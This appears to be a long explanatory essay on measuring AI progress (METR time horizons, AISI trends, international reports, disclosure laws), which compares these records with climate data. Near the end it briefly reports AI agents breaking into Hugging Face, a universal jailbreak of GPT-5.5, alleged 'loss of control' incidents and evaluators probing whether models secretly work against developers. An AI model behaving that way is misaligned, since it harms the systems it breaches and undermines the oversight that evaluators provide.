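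With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, which is close to METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, the curve predicts:

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

The same curve crosses 80% at only about 70 minutes. The horizon measures difficulty, and the model usually works several times faster than a person.

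To estimate the error, METR randomly resamples the task families, tasks and attempts many times and refits the curve each time. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) reported a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. The top of the interval is more than four times the bottom, compared with over eleven times with the older suite, which had fewer long tasks.

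### Choices that change the horizon

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculation, which had included a penalty on steep curves. Such penalties are a common way to stop a formula from following random noise too closely, but this one made every curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, this pushed the point where the curve crossed 50% towards longer tasks. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about six weeks' growth if horizons double every four months.

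The error was small compared with the effect of choices on which reasonable people could disagree. METR's analyst tried several of these choices on Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time.

| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Pretending it passed every task under 15 minutes | about 9 h |
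| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Using only unpublished tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Using only unpublished tasks and adjusting for errors | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, a better performance lowers the score, which looks absurd. This happens because the formula gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a very short task. When the model does fail a few, the whole fitted curve becomes shallower and crosses 50% at a longer task length.

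The human completion times are approximate. METR estimates that 80% of times from individual attempts are within a factor of about three of the task's true length. When nobody has been timed completing a task, a researcher estimates its length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four. In the January suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The tasks with the longest recorded times are the most likely to have been overestimated, which tends to make the best models look more capable than they are.

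The drop on unpublished tasks comes mostly from a few machine-learning problems that Opus 4.6 solved unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the published tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised these problems. More likely, there are so few long tasks that a handful can change the result a lot.

METR publishes its analysis code and test results, so an outsider can repeat these calculations or try a different curve, and at least one person, Gus Hamilton, has. But only 34 of the 228 tasks, or 15%, are public, so an outsider can't measure a horizon again on the same tasks. METR keeps the rest private because a developer could otherwise train a model on them, deliberately or by accident.

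In METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors still believed its core results but thought many people overstated how precise the measurements were.

### The UK government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, draws on its own tests of more than 30 systems since November 2023 for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Researchers repeated each task ten times per model unless otherwise stated, and plotted the best result so far in each subject.

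In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of the software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. The length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate doubled roughly every eight months. AISI describes this doubling time as an upper bound, so growth may have been faster. AISI calculated it using METR's method but its own tasks, and relied on experts' estimates of how long each task would take.

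Some of the results need careful reading. AISI reports that models now beat the expert baseline on open-ended biology questions by up to 60% in relative terms. The experts, who had PhDs or similar experience, scored 38%, so the best model scored about 61%, which is a large lead but still well short of a perfect score.

AISI mostly publishes combined results because it wants to show broad trends, not rank companies. It also withholds the details of its most dangerous tests, such as those on biological weapons, because they could help someone build such weapons. Outsiders therefore have neither the tasks nor the full results for each model, and can't check AISI's trends in either of the two ways.

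### Test scores and everyday work

METR and AISI both favour tasks with a clear right answer, which are tidier than most work. Naam argues that charts built on such tasks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He uses figures that Google and OpenAI have released about their own staff's use of AI to estimate that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from test scores give tasks 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

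Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an insider might be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would still leave a gap of about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives another reason to think that the tests overstate the models' abilities. Epoch tried six models, including the two at the top of its index, on real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

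Company data are no better, though. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But OpenAI also warned that staff may have handed over different kinds of task as the models improved. Success varied by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs finished models. If staff went from splitting their requests equally between these two jobs to three-quarters monitoring, the average success rate would rise from 52% to 65.5% with no improvement in the model. Moving a weather station to a warmer site creates the same kind of false trend, and outsiders can't correct for such trends without the individual records.

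METR has looked more closely at one company, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Naam concedes that the charts may be "narrowly correct" about the tests, so his article's title is too strong. His evidence is a good reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of ordinary office work, and METR also warns against that reading.

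METR has since tried to narrow the gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, presents new results from its tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Tasks like this are closer to real research, but staff must grade them by judgement, which makes the scores harder for others to reproduce.

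### The AI Index and the OECD

Many officials first see these numbers in Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report that began in 2017. It covers far more topics than the other series, including research papers, investment, jobs, laws and public opinion, and readers can download the data behind its charts. But the AI Index takes most of its figures from other sources. Some come from commercial firms that track investments or job advertisements and would charge outsiders to check the underlying records. Others come from Epoch AI, which lists the AI Index among the publications that cite its research.

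The OECD publishes figures on how many businesses use AI, which national statistical offices collect through surveys. These are probably the most conventional statistics on AI, because the offices sample firms by documented methods and ask them set questions. Anybody can download the national percentages, but individual firms' answers are confidential. The surveys show how widely AI has spread, but a firm where three people use a chatbot can give the same answer as one that has automated half its work.

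The OECD also runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software searches news reports for cases where AI caused harm or could have done so, and groups articles about the same event. Each entry links to the articles. The count depends on news coverage as well as on how many incidents occur. If newspapers write twice as much about AI, the count will probably rise even if AI causes no more harm. The monitor will also miss any incident that a company keeps quiet.

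### How the AI series compare with climate records

| Series | What outsiders can download | What they can't repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's model database | The full table, with notes on the estimates | Company calculations that use unpublished figures |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Index values and benchmark scores | Tests with private questions |
| METR's time horizons | Test results and analysis code | Tests on the 85% of tasks that are private |
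| AISI's trends report | A report with charts | The tests and the calculation of trends |
| AI Index | The data behind its charts | Work by commercial data firms |
| OECD data | National survey results, incident entries | Individual survey answers, the full news search |

Few of these series are independent of each other. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its values directly from METR, and the AI Index draws on Epoch, so the same figure in three reports may come from a single measurement. AISI's cybersecurity series comes closest to an independent check. It uses different tasks and still shows task length doubling within about eight months, so METR's choice of tasks probably doesn't account for the growth. But AISI used METR's method, so a flaw in that method would affect both series, just as an error in NOAA's station collection would also affect NASA's temperatures.

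The best groups document their revisions well. METR lists changes by date and keeps its old series online. When it moved to new testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks in both systems, much as scientists run an old and a new instrument side by side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes in the old system and 164 in the new one, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records changes to its definitions, such as its 2024 switch from confidence grades to 90% ranges.

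METR also corrected its March mistake about a year after it introduced the measure, whereas the first error in the satellite temperatures took eight years to find. But in August 2026, one answer on METR's web page still gave GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, though METR had raised its estimate to 3 hours 34 minutes in January.

The AI series are short. METR's goes back to models from 2019, while HadCRUT5 begins in 1850. When METR changed its suite in January, it re-measured only 14 of 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others.

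The stated errors in the AI data are large, but the quantities being measured are also growing fast. One way to compare records is by how long the quantity takes to grow by the size of the error. The 2021 correction to the CO2 scale equaled about 25 days of growth. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 spans about two doublings, or eight to nine months of growth at recent rates. If frontier models' compute grows four- to fivefold a year, as Epoch has estimated, a "speculative" compute estimate could be off by more than two years of growth in either direction.

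By this test, the global temperature for a single year does worse than METR's horizons. The margin of ±0.13 °C for 2024 equals about five years of warming, though much of it comes from uncertainty about nineteenth-century temperatures. Scientists can be sure of the warming because they have so many years of data, whereas AI test scores have risen steeply enough for researchers to be sure of the rise without such a long record.

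The steepness of the trend is much less certain. When METR changed its task suite, the doubling time for the whole series stayed at about 196 days, but the recent rates changed a good deal. These figures predate the March correction.

| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6-fold and 6.9-fold |
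| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold and 17-fold |

METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, which would change the measured trend even if the models were the same. METR also included fewer models in the new series, so the comparison isn't exact. A government that wants to know what AI will do in two years needs the recent rate most, but it has only a few years of data to estimate it from.

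## How do the international AI reports use these public figures?

Few ministers will read METR's confidence intervals. They are more likely to see a single number in an international report, where writers have chosen it, rounded it and put it in a sentence. This process can add good judgement, but it can also introduce mistakes, especially when the writers are hurried. The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN AI panel's preliminary report contain examples of both.

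### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

AISI hosts the secretariat of the report that the UK government commissioned at Bletchley Park, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. Nine of the secretariat's staff come from AISI and five from Mila, a Quebec AI institute with which Bengio is affiliated. AISI therefore helps run an assessment of a field in which it also publishes data.

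According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), more than 30 people write the text, and specialists comment on early drafts. The team then sends a combined draft to an international advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. The team counts over 100 experts in all. Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

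The writers consider the comments and use them "where appropriate". The IPCC answers each comment in writing and publishes the exchange, but Bengio's team describes no requirement to do this, so an outsider can't look up what OpenAI wanted to change or whether the writers agreed.

Governments have a much smaller role in the AI reports than in the IPCC. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) explain in a summary on Bengio's website that 29 nations, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one member of the advisory panel. The list includes China, India and Saudi Arabia but not the United States, where most frontier developers are based. The panel gave "technical feedback only", and nobody approved the text line by line. Bengio is ultimately responsible for the text, which, according to the disclaimer, doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

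This makes the report quick to publish. It covers evidence published before December 2025 and came out about two months later, in early February 2026. The IPCC's physical-science volume came out more than six months after its cut-off for publications. Government delegates also could not have deleted an awkward chart from the AI report, as they did in 2014 with the IPCC's chart of emissions by income group. But any government that dislikes one of the report's findings can say it never agreed to it, including the 29 that nominated experts.

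Bengio's team also doesn't use a scale of calibrated language. They call something "likely" or "plausible" without tying these words to probabilities.

To keep up with the field, the team published two short "key updates" in October and November 2025, between its first and second full editions.

### Five charts and their sources

The chapter on capabilities has eight numbered figures. Three are diagrams that explain neural networks, the stages of AI development and AI agents. The other five present data, four of them from Epoch AI and METR. The fifth comes from an experiment by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, in which a model called s1 solved more maths and science problems when it used more computation on each answer.

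The classification below is this reference's own, and so is the last column.

| What the chart shows | Source | Type of source | What the numbers depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top scores on four benchmarks, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | Non-profit | Test runs on developers' models |
| Scores of s1 with more computation per answer | Muennighoff and colleagues | Academic | The researchers' own experiment |
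| Training compute of leading models, 2012–2025 | Epoch AI | Non-profit | Company disclosures and outside estimates |
| Length of software tasks completed 80% of the time | METR | Non-profit | METR's tests and its timings of people |
| Yearly revenue of major AI companies | Epoch AI | Non-profit | Estimates from what is known of company sales |

Four of the charts came from non-profits, one from academics, and none from a developer or a government. None came from AISI's trends report, which came out in December 2025, just after the cut-off. Epoch also supplied a chart of training costs in the chapter on managing risks.

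Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, was in the writing group, and Nestor Maslej, first author of Stanford's 2025 AI Index, was one of the core writers. IPCC authors often assess their own papers too, and it would be odd to exclude the people who know the data best. The bigger worry is that four of the five charts rely on two organisations, so a mistake at one could affect much of the chapter.

A non-profit's chart can still depend on what companies disclose. The captions of the compute and revenue charts name Epoch but don't show how much the charts depend on company disclosures. The s1 chart depends on them least, because Muennighoff's team started from a model that anyone can download, and other researchers can repeat the experiment.

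The chapter's text relies on companies more than its charts do. Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside each reference that a for-profit AI company published, or whose authors mostly work for one. By our count, 92 of the 281 sources that the chapter introduces have an asterisk, or 33%. That somewhat overstates the dependence, because the first 39 sources belong to a table of example systems, where a developer's own document is the obvious source, and 31 of them have an asterisk. Without that table, the share is 61 of 242, or 25%.

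Counting references gives a passing mention the same weight as a central claim, so it helps to check a few claims directly. The writers state that leading models score over 80% on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, and cite Google's report on its own Gemini 2.5 models. For scores above 90% on MMLU, a test of undergraduate subjects, they cite an OpenAI announcement. Yet the GPQA line in the chapter's first data chart comes from Epoch, so the writers had a source outside Google for the same benchmark but didn't cite it for the claim in the text.

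### What happens to a number in a sentence

Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can "reliably" complete some half-hour programming tasks. They are using METR's measure at an 80% success rate, so an agent can fail one attempt in five and still count as reliable. In the same chapter, they warn that 80% probably isn't good enough for letting AI work alone in many professional settings. On the IPCC's scale, a probability of 80% would count as "likely" but not "very likely".

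Projections for training compute are more of a problem, because the section on 2030 gives two different figures. Its opening box of key points says the compute used for the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, while the main text a few paragraphs later says roughly 3,000-fold. The chapter puts recent growth at about five times a year, which yields 125 after three years (5³) and 3,125 after five (5⁵), so the two figures may have different starting points. The chapter doesn't explain the difference, and a government that planned its electricity supply around one figure would be badly wrong if the other were true.

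The estimates of efficiency have a similar problem. Researchers think developers need between two and six times less compute each year to reach the same performance. The chapter says that progress at the upper bound could cut the compute needed by 10 to 100 times by 2030. But a sixfold cut each year would reduce it almost 1,300 times over four years. A total cut of 10 to 100 times over that period requires only 1.8 to 3.2 times a year, which is near the bottom of the range.

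METR's results also lose something on the way. According to the chapter's technical supplement, models that succeed half the time on tasks of 2.5 hours fall below 25% at four hours. The supplement also puts the 80% mark at 20 to 30 minutes. If METR's formula gives 80% at 25 minutes and 50% at 150 minutes, then:

β = ln 4 / ln 6 ≈ 0.77

chance of success at 240 minutes = 1 / (1 + (240/150)^0.77) ≈ 41%

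The raw results at four hours may be worse than the fitted curve, since METR has few tasks of that length. But a reader who has only the supplement will think that performance drops sharply as tasks get longer, when METR's fitted curve declines gradually.

One number was out of date by the time the report appeared. The chapter says that the most capable systems succeed half the time on tasks that take just over two hours, but METR's January table already listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes.

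None of this changes the chapter's main finding, that capabilities are improving fast and unevenly. A careful reader would find the mistakes by checking the arithmetic. A week of line-by-line review by delegates might have caught the one in the key points, but it might have missed the others. The IPCC's error about Himalayan glaciers was also in a chapter, where no government had gone through the wording.

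### What the writers say is missing

Each section of the capabilities chapter lists evidence gaps. Bengio and colleagues blame the gaps about how developers build their systems on "a lack of publicly available information". They think outsiders know least about the systems companies use only internally. They accept that companies need some secrecy to protect trade secrets, but say it makes the models harder for independent researchers and policymakers to study.

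They write that "there is no single, comprehensive, and continuously updated synthesis of AI capabilities", and they count their own report among the "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field". Most developers don't track or disclose whether a model saw the benchmark questions during training, so outsiders can't tell how much of a score comes from memorization.

Forecasting is weaker still. Researchers "cannot reliably predict when AI systems will have certain capabilities", and the chapter presents four OECD scenarios for 2030 instead of a forecast. In the slowest, progress stalls and AI still needs a lot of human help. In the fastest, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and pursues broad goals on its own. The chapter treats all four as plausible and gives no probabilities.

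The IPCC doesn't give probabilities for its emissions scenarios either. But future emissions depend largely on what governments and companies decide, while the OECD's scenarios also depend on technical questions that nobody can answer yet, such as whether larger training runs will keep producing more capable models.

The chapter on managing risks explains why better science wouldn't close all these gaps: "AI developers possess critical information about their AI systems that external stakeholders lack." The evidence dilemma therefore has two causes. Some evidence doesn't exist yet, because researchers don't know how to test for a danger or because its effects take years to appear. Other evidence exists but is held inside a company. Competition and slow institutions make it hard to act even on evidence that everyone has.

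The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the dilemma mainly as a matter of timing, because "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late" to decide. It calls the problem "serious but not insurmountable" and recommends tests that change as models improve, methods for looking inside models, and tracking how systems behave after release.

A long observational record would help with evidence that arrives late, because a trend can give warning before the harm is obvious. It would not help much with evidence that companies don't publish.

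### How the UN panel works

The UN Secretary-General drew up a shortlist of experts, and member states appointed the panel's members, who serve as individuals. Two are from the United States and two from China.

The panel states in its disclaimer that it "exercised full discretion" over the content, and that the text represents a broad consensus which no member has to endorse in full. Governments don't approve the text, so in this respect the panel's report is more like Bengio's than the IPCC's. The panel plans to revise its preliminary report during the year and to issue thematic briefs as developments arise.

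At least four members of the panel are also listed as having worked on the 2026 safety report: Bengio, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. The assessments also share a data source, since the panel's benchmark chart, like the one in Bengio's report, draws on Epoch. Readers should therefore not take agreement between the two documents as two separate groups reaching the same conclusion.

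The panel estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Both ends of that range match rates that researchers have calculated from METR's measurements. Bengio and colleagues use only the seven-month rate, and on that basis they expect AI to complete tasks of several days by 2030.

The two rates soon lead to very different forecasts, yet Bengio, as co-chair of the panel, put his name to both versions within five months. The panel's wider range is better because the recent models METR tested had improved faster than the long-run trend.

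### Following the FrontierMath line back to the test

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch keeps mostly private. When Epoch released the benchmark in 2024, the best models solved under 2% of it. The panel's chart shows Tiers 1–3, while the hardest problems are in Tier 4. The panel says the top score on Tiers 1–3 rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of the test. According to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Bengio and colleagues had described the problems as vetted by over 60 mathematicians. Their chart, whose FrontierMath line ends in November 2025, predates the correction.

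The panel's chart is harder to date. It has two titles, one ending in April 2026 and the other in May. Judging by those dates alone, the line predates the correction. But the panel released its report on 1 July, 19 days after Epoch's update, and didn't specify in the chart or the sentence about it which version of the test the scores refer to.

The scores raise a doubt, though. FrontierMath had about 350 problems, 50 of them in Tier 4, so 42% is about 147 problems. Even if every Tier 4 problem was faulty, so were nearly 100 of the 300 or so in Tiers 1–3. If all those faults had produced wrong answers in Epoch's answer key, a model that made no mistakes would have scored at most about 68% on Tiers 1–3. So either many of the errors didn't affect the answer, which is possible if they were only unclear wording, or the 88% score comes from the corrected test.

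The starting point is also surprisingly high. Bengio's team reported roughly 20% for o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025, and about 25% for GPT-5, released that August. The panel puts the best score at 19% as early as January. It might have included a result that the earlier report left out, or Epoch might have rescored old models on the corrected problems. Epoch usually plots a score at the model's release date, so a chart that ends in May could contain results from June.

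The dates place the chart before the correction, but the scores may come from after it, and only a version number could confirm which. Readers who compare the two reports will see FrontierMath scores rise from about 25% to 88% and may credit the whole increase to better models, when part of it could come from better questions. For the same reason, NOAA told laboratories not to mix the old and new CO2 scales in one record, even though its correction was far smaller.

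Most of the rise is surely real, since no plausible number of bad questions could account for an improvement of this size. It was also faster than experts had forecast. In the safety report, they gave even odds that AI would reach 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems. Five months later, the panel reported 88% on Tiers 1–3, which include harder problems.

### Does the panel rely on the companies it warns about?

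The panel is concerned that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models. Government experts mostly see "the testing data that developers choose to share", so assurance about safety depends on the developers' goodwill.

A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden challenged the panel's own use of evidence. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that its claims about capabilities "rest heavily on developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence", such as the benchmark scores and the doubling time for tasks. They say the panel can't call self-assessment a weakness and then use such evidence without explaining how it corrects for the problem.

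"Developer-produced" doesn't describe these examples very well. The benchmark chart comes from Epoch and the task lengths from METR, and neither organisation sells AI models. None of the five data charts in the safety report comes directly from a developer either. The panel's warning also concerns tests of whether a model is dangerous, while its chart shows tests of how capable a model is, and the panel could reasonably trust one kind of result more than the other.

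"Developer-adjacent" is more accurate, though it covers very different cases. METR needs a company's model but runs and scores the tests itself. An estimate of training compute may consist almost entirely of numbers from the company. The panel's chart is somewhere in between. Its vertical axis is labelled "best published score", which doesn't show whether Epoch or the developer ran the test.

So the criticism is strongest as a complaint about explanation. The panel tells readers that evidence from developers is suspect but doesn't mark which scores in its chart came from them. Bengio's asterisks are an easy way to do part of this marking, but they identify who published a source, not who supplied the data. Epoch's database has no asterisk, even for entries that repeat a company's announcement.

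Tucker and colleagues have other doubts about the panel's independence, as they find it unclear whether governments filter what it publishes. The disclaimer about full discretion partly answers this, but it doesn't cover who sets the agenda, and the panel has to deliver its reports in time for the UN's Global Dialogue.

They also object that the report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and includes no declarations of members' interests. They stress that this isn't evidence that anyone has captured the panel. By their account, the IPCC keeps its declarations confidential and has a committee review them, so they are asking the panel to be more open than the IPCC on this point.

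The article discloses that Dignum herself sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism, has also received money from the Omidyar Network.

Their last objection is that the panel smooths over disagreements, although documenting them is part of its mandate. The report does include some conflicting findings. On jobs, it cites both a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI and Danish data that show almost no effect. The panel attributes the contrast to differences between the two countries' institutions, and doesn't say whether any of its 40 members interpreted the evidence differently.

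## What can outsiders know when developers hold the data?

The Umeå researchers wanted the UN panel to mark which of its evidence came from developers. For many facts about AI, developers are the only possible source. Carbon dioxide and CFC-11 mix into an atmosphere that anyone can sample, which is how stations in Hawaii and South Korea detected CFC-11 production that nobody had reported. Nothing comparable escapes when a company trains a model. The training data and internal test results are files on the company's computers, and outsiders learn about them only if somebody at the company publishes them or a law forces the company to hand them over.

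### What outsiders can observe

| Fact | Who can observe it |
|---|---|
| How a released model answers | Anyone who pays for access or downloads the model |
| Where data centres are and how much power they can draw | Anyone with satellite photos, building permits and power records |
| Training compute | The developer and, in part, any cloud company that rents it the chips |
| Training data | The developer |
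| How staff use models inside the company | The developer |
| Unreleased models | The developer and any testers it invites |

Public benchmark scores exist because of the first row. But a paying user tests a finished product, including any filters and hidden instructions the developer has added, and the developer can change these at any time. Some tests need access to the inside of the model. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes one that reads a model's internal activity to judge whether its answers are honest. For closed models, only evaluators to whom the developer gives deeper access can use this test. Anyone can look inside an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer lets people download, but they can't reconstruct the training data from the parameters.

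Data centres are the nearest thing AI has to a smokestack. Suppose photos and permits show that a site can draw 100 megawatts. An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so the site could run about 71,000 of them. If they all trained one model for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% of their top speed, they would perform:

71,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

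This is an upper limit for that site over those 90 days. The true figure could be a tenth of that, because the company may use most of the chips to answer customers' questions or run small experiments. It may also spread one training run over several sites. Outsiders can therefore use a satellite photo to rule out an impossible claim about training compute, but not to check whether a plausible claim is true.

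Unreleased models are the most serious gap for a government that wants early warning. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for seven months the public could not test the best model in existence. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four to seven months, a model seven months ahead can complete tasks about 2 to 3.4 times as long. Developers don't have to release a model at all, and they can use an unreleased one to help build its successor.

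### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers, mostly at American universities, have tried to measure how much developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition of their scoring system, which has 100 indicators worth one point each. One indicator is whether a company discloses the compute it used for a model's final training run.

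| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The team's search of public sources | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that companies submitted | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7 companies, the team's own search for 6 | 41 | 95 |

The scoring takes some judgement. OpenAI wrote that it had trained its o3 model on public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users and human trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* found it unclear which methods OpenAI had used to get the data. The public information, for instance, could have come from ready-made datasets or from web pages OpenAI had collected itself.

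Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency improved in 2024 and then fell back to about where it started. The averages alone are weak evidence for this, because the team changed its method each time. In 2024 a company could earn points by revealing something new in its report, and companies did so on an average of 16.6 indicators. The public gained information this way, but it came from companies willing to take part. In 2025 the team kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. It also added companies that hadn't submitted reports, such as xAI, which scored 14. To find out how much of the fall came from the new indicators, someone would have to score the same companies on both sets.

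Six companies lost points between 2024 and 2025, from 2 for Amazon to 37 for Mistral. The newcomers therefore can't explain the whole decline, though the stricter questions might. The clearest step backwards came from AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer. In 2024 it disclosed that it had used 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train its model, but in 2025 it gave no figure, even though its overall score was far higher than in 2023.

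Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the economic effects of that use. These include the quantities an observational record of AI would most need. Publishing a model's parameters doesn't seem to make a company open about the rest. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all publish theirs, and they averaged only 30. IBM scored 95, which shows a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses and isn't competing to build the most capable model, so it has less to lose from disclosure than OpenAI or Google.

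The Index also gives a point for disclosing a number, whether or not the number is right. Some developers may not have the number. A company that rents its chips needs its cloud provider to tell it how much energy the chips used. Since 2025, the team has given credit to companies that say so and name the provider.

### Who sees what the law requires

The Index judged models that companies had chosen as their flagships by May 2025, before the main laws took effect. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to document many of the facts that Epoch AI has to estimate. They must record the number of parameters, the training compute and the origin of the training data. Developers must give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities on request, but those bodies must keep it confidential. The public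 gets a summary of the training data, with amounts given in broad ranges.

Developers must also notify the Commission when a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models it considers a systemic risk. Readers of such a list could infer that a model is probably above the threshold, but not by how much.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Its documentation form marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or businesses that build on the model. It has no column for the public, though the code encourages companies to consider publishing some of the information. Wan and colleagues found that companies that signed the code scored slightly higher than others, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

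On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In some circumstances it can also test a model itself.

California's law, in force since January 2026, concentrates on safety. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish their safety procedures and a report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and send it a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally every three months or so. Of all the requirements in these laws, these summaries come closest to covering unreleased models, but they are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 the office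 must publish a yearly report with anonymised, combined information on incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state.

None of these laws requires developers to publish their training compute. A regulator that holds the figure can use it to enforce the law but can't share it with other governments as evidence. The Commission could know the compute behind every large model sold in Europe while Brazil and Kenya still rely on outside estimates. The laws don't give the UN AI panel a right to see the documents either. Climate science would have a similar problem if each country's weather service could read only the thermometers on its own territory and had to keep the results to itself.

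Lawsuits can reveal records that no statute requires a company to publish. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Such cases are slow, and courts look for evidence about one company's conduct rather than a trend.

### Access by invitation

Governments also get information by agreement. OpenAI has voluntary arrangements with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), which reposts material from OpenAI, reports that AISI had been testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse every week since May 2025, with tools that the public can't use.

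AISI can only run the checks that a company arranges. When it tested GPT-5.5, experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards on any subject. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI couldn't properly test the final version, so the public had only the company's word that the fix worked.

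In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders see much more, after AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, that July. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that evaluators embedded in a company should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of six companies, including these two, then signed a White House document with a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The pledge is voluntary and does not specify how the reviews should work.

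The companies then bargained over the terms. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks, who said both companies had recently been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it would redact confidential information but wasn't asking to approve whole reports. Anthropic had named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

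OpenAI has given more detail. On 16 November 2026, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. The blogger thezvi quotes their terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff it hasn't approved |
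| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Narrower than the assessment METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

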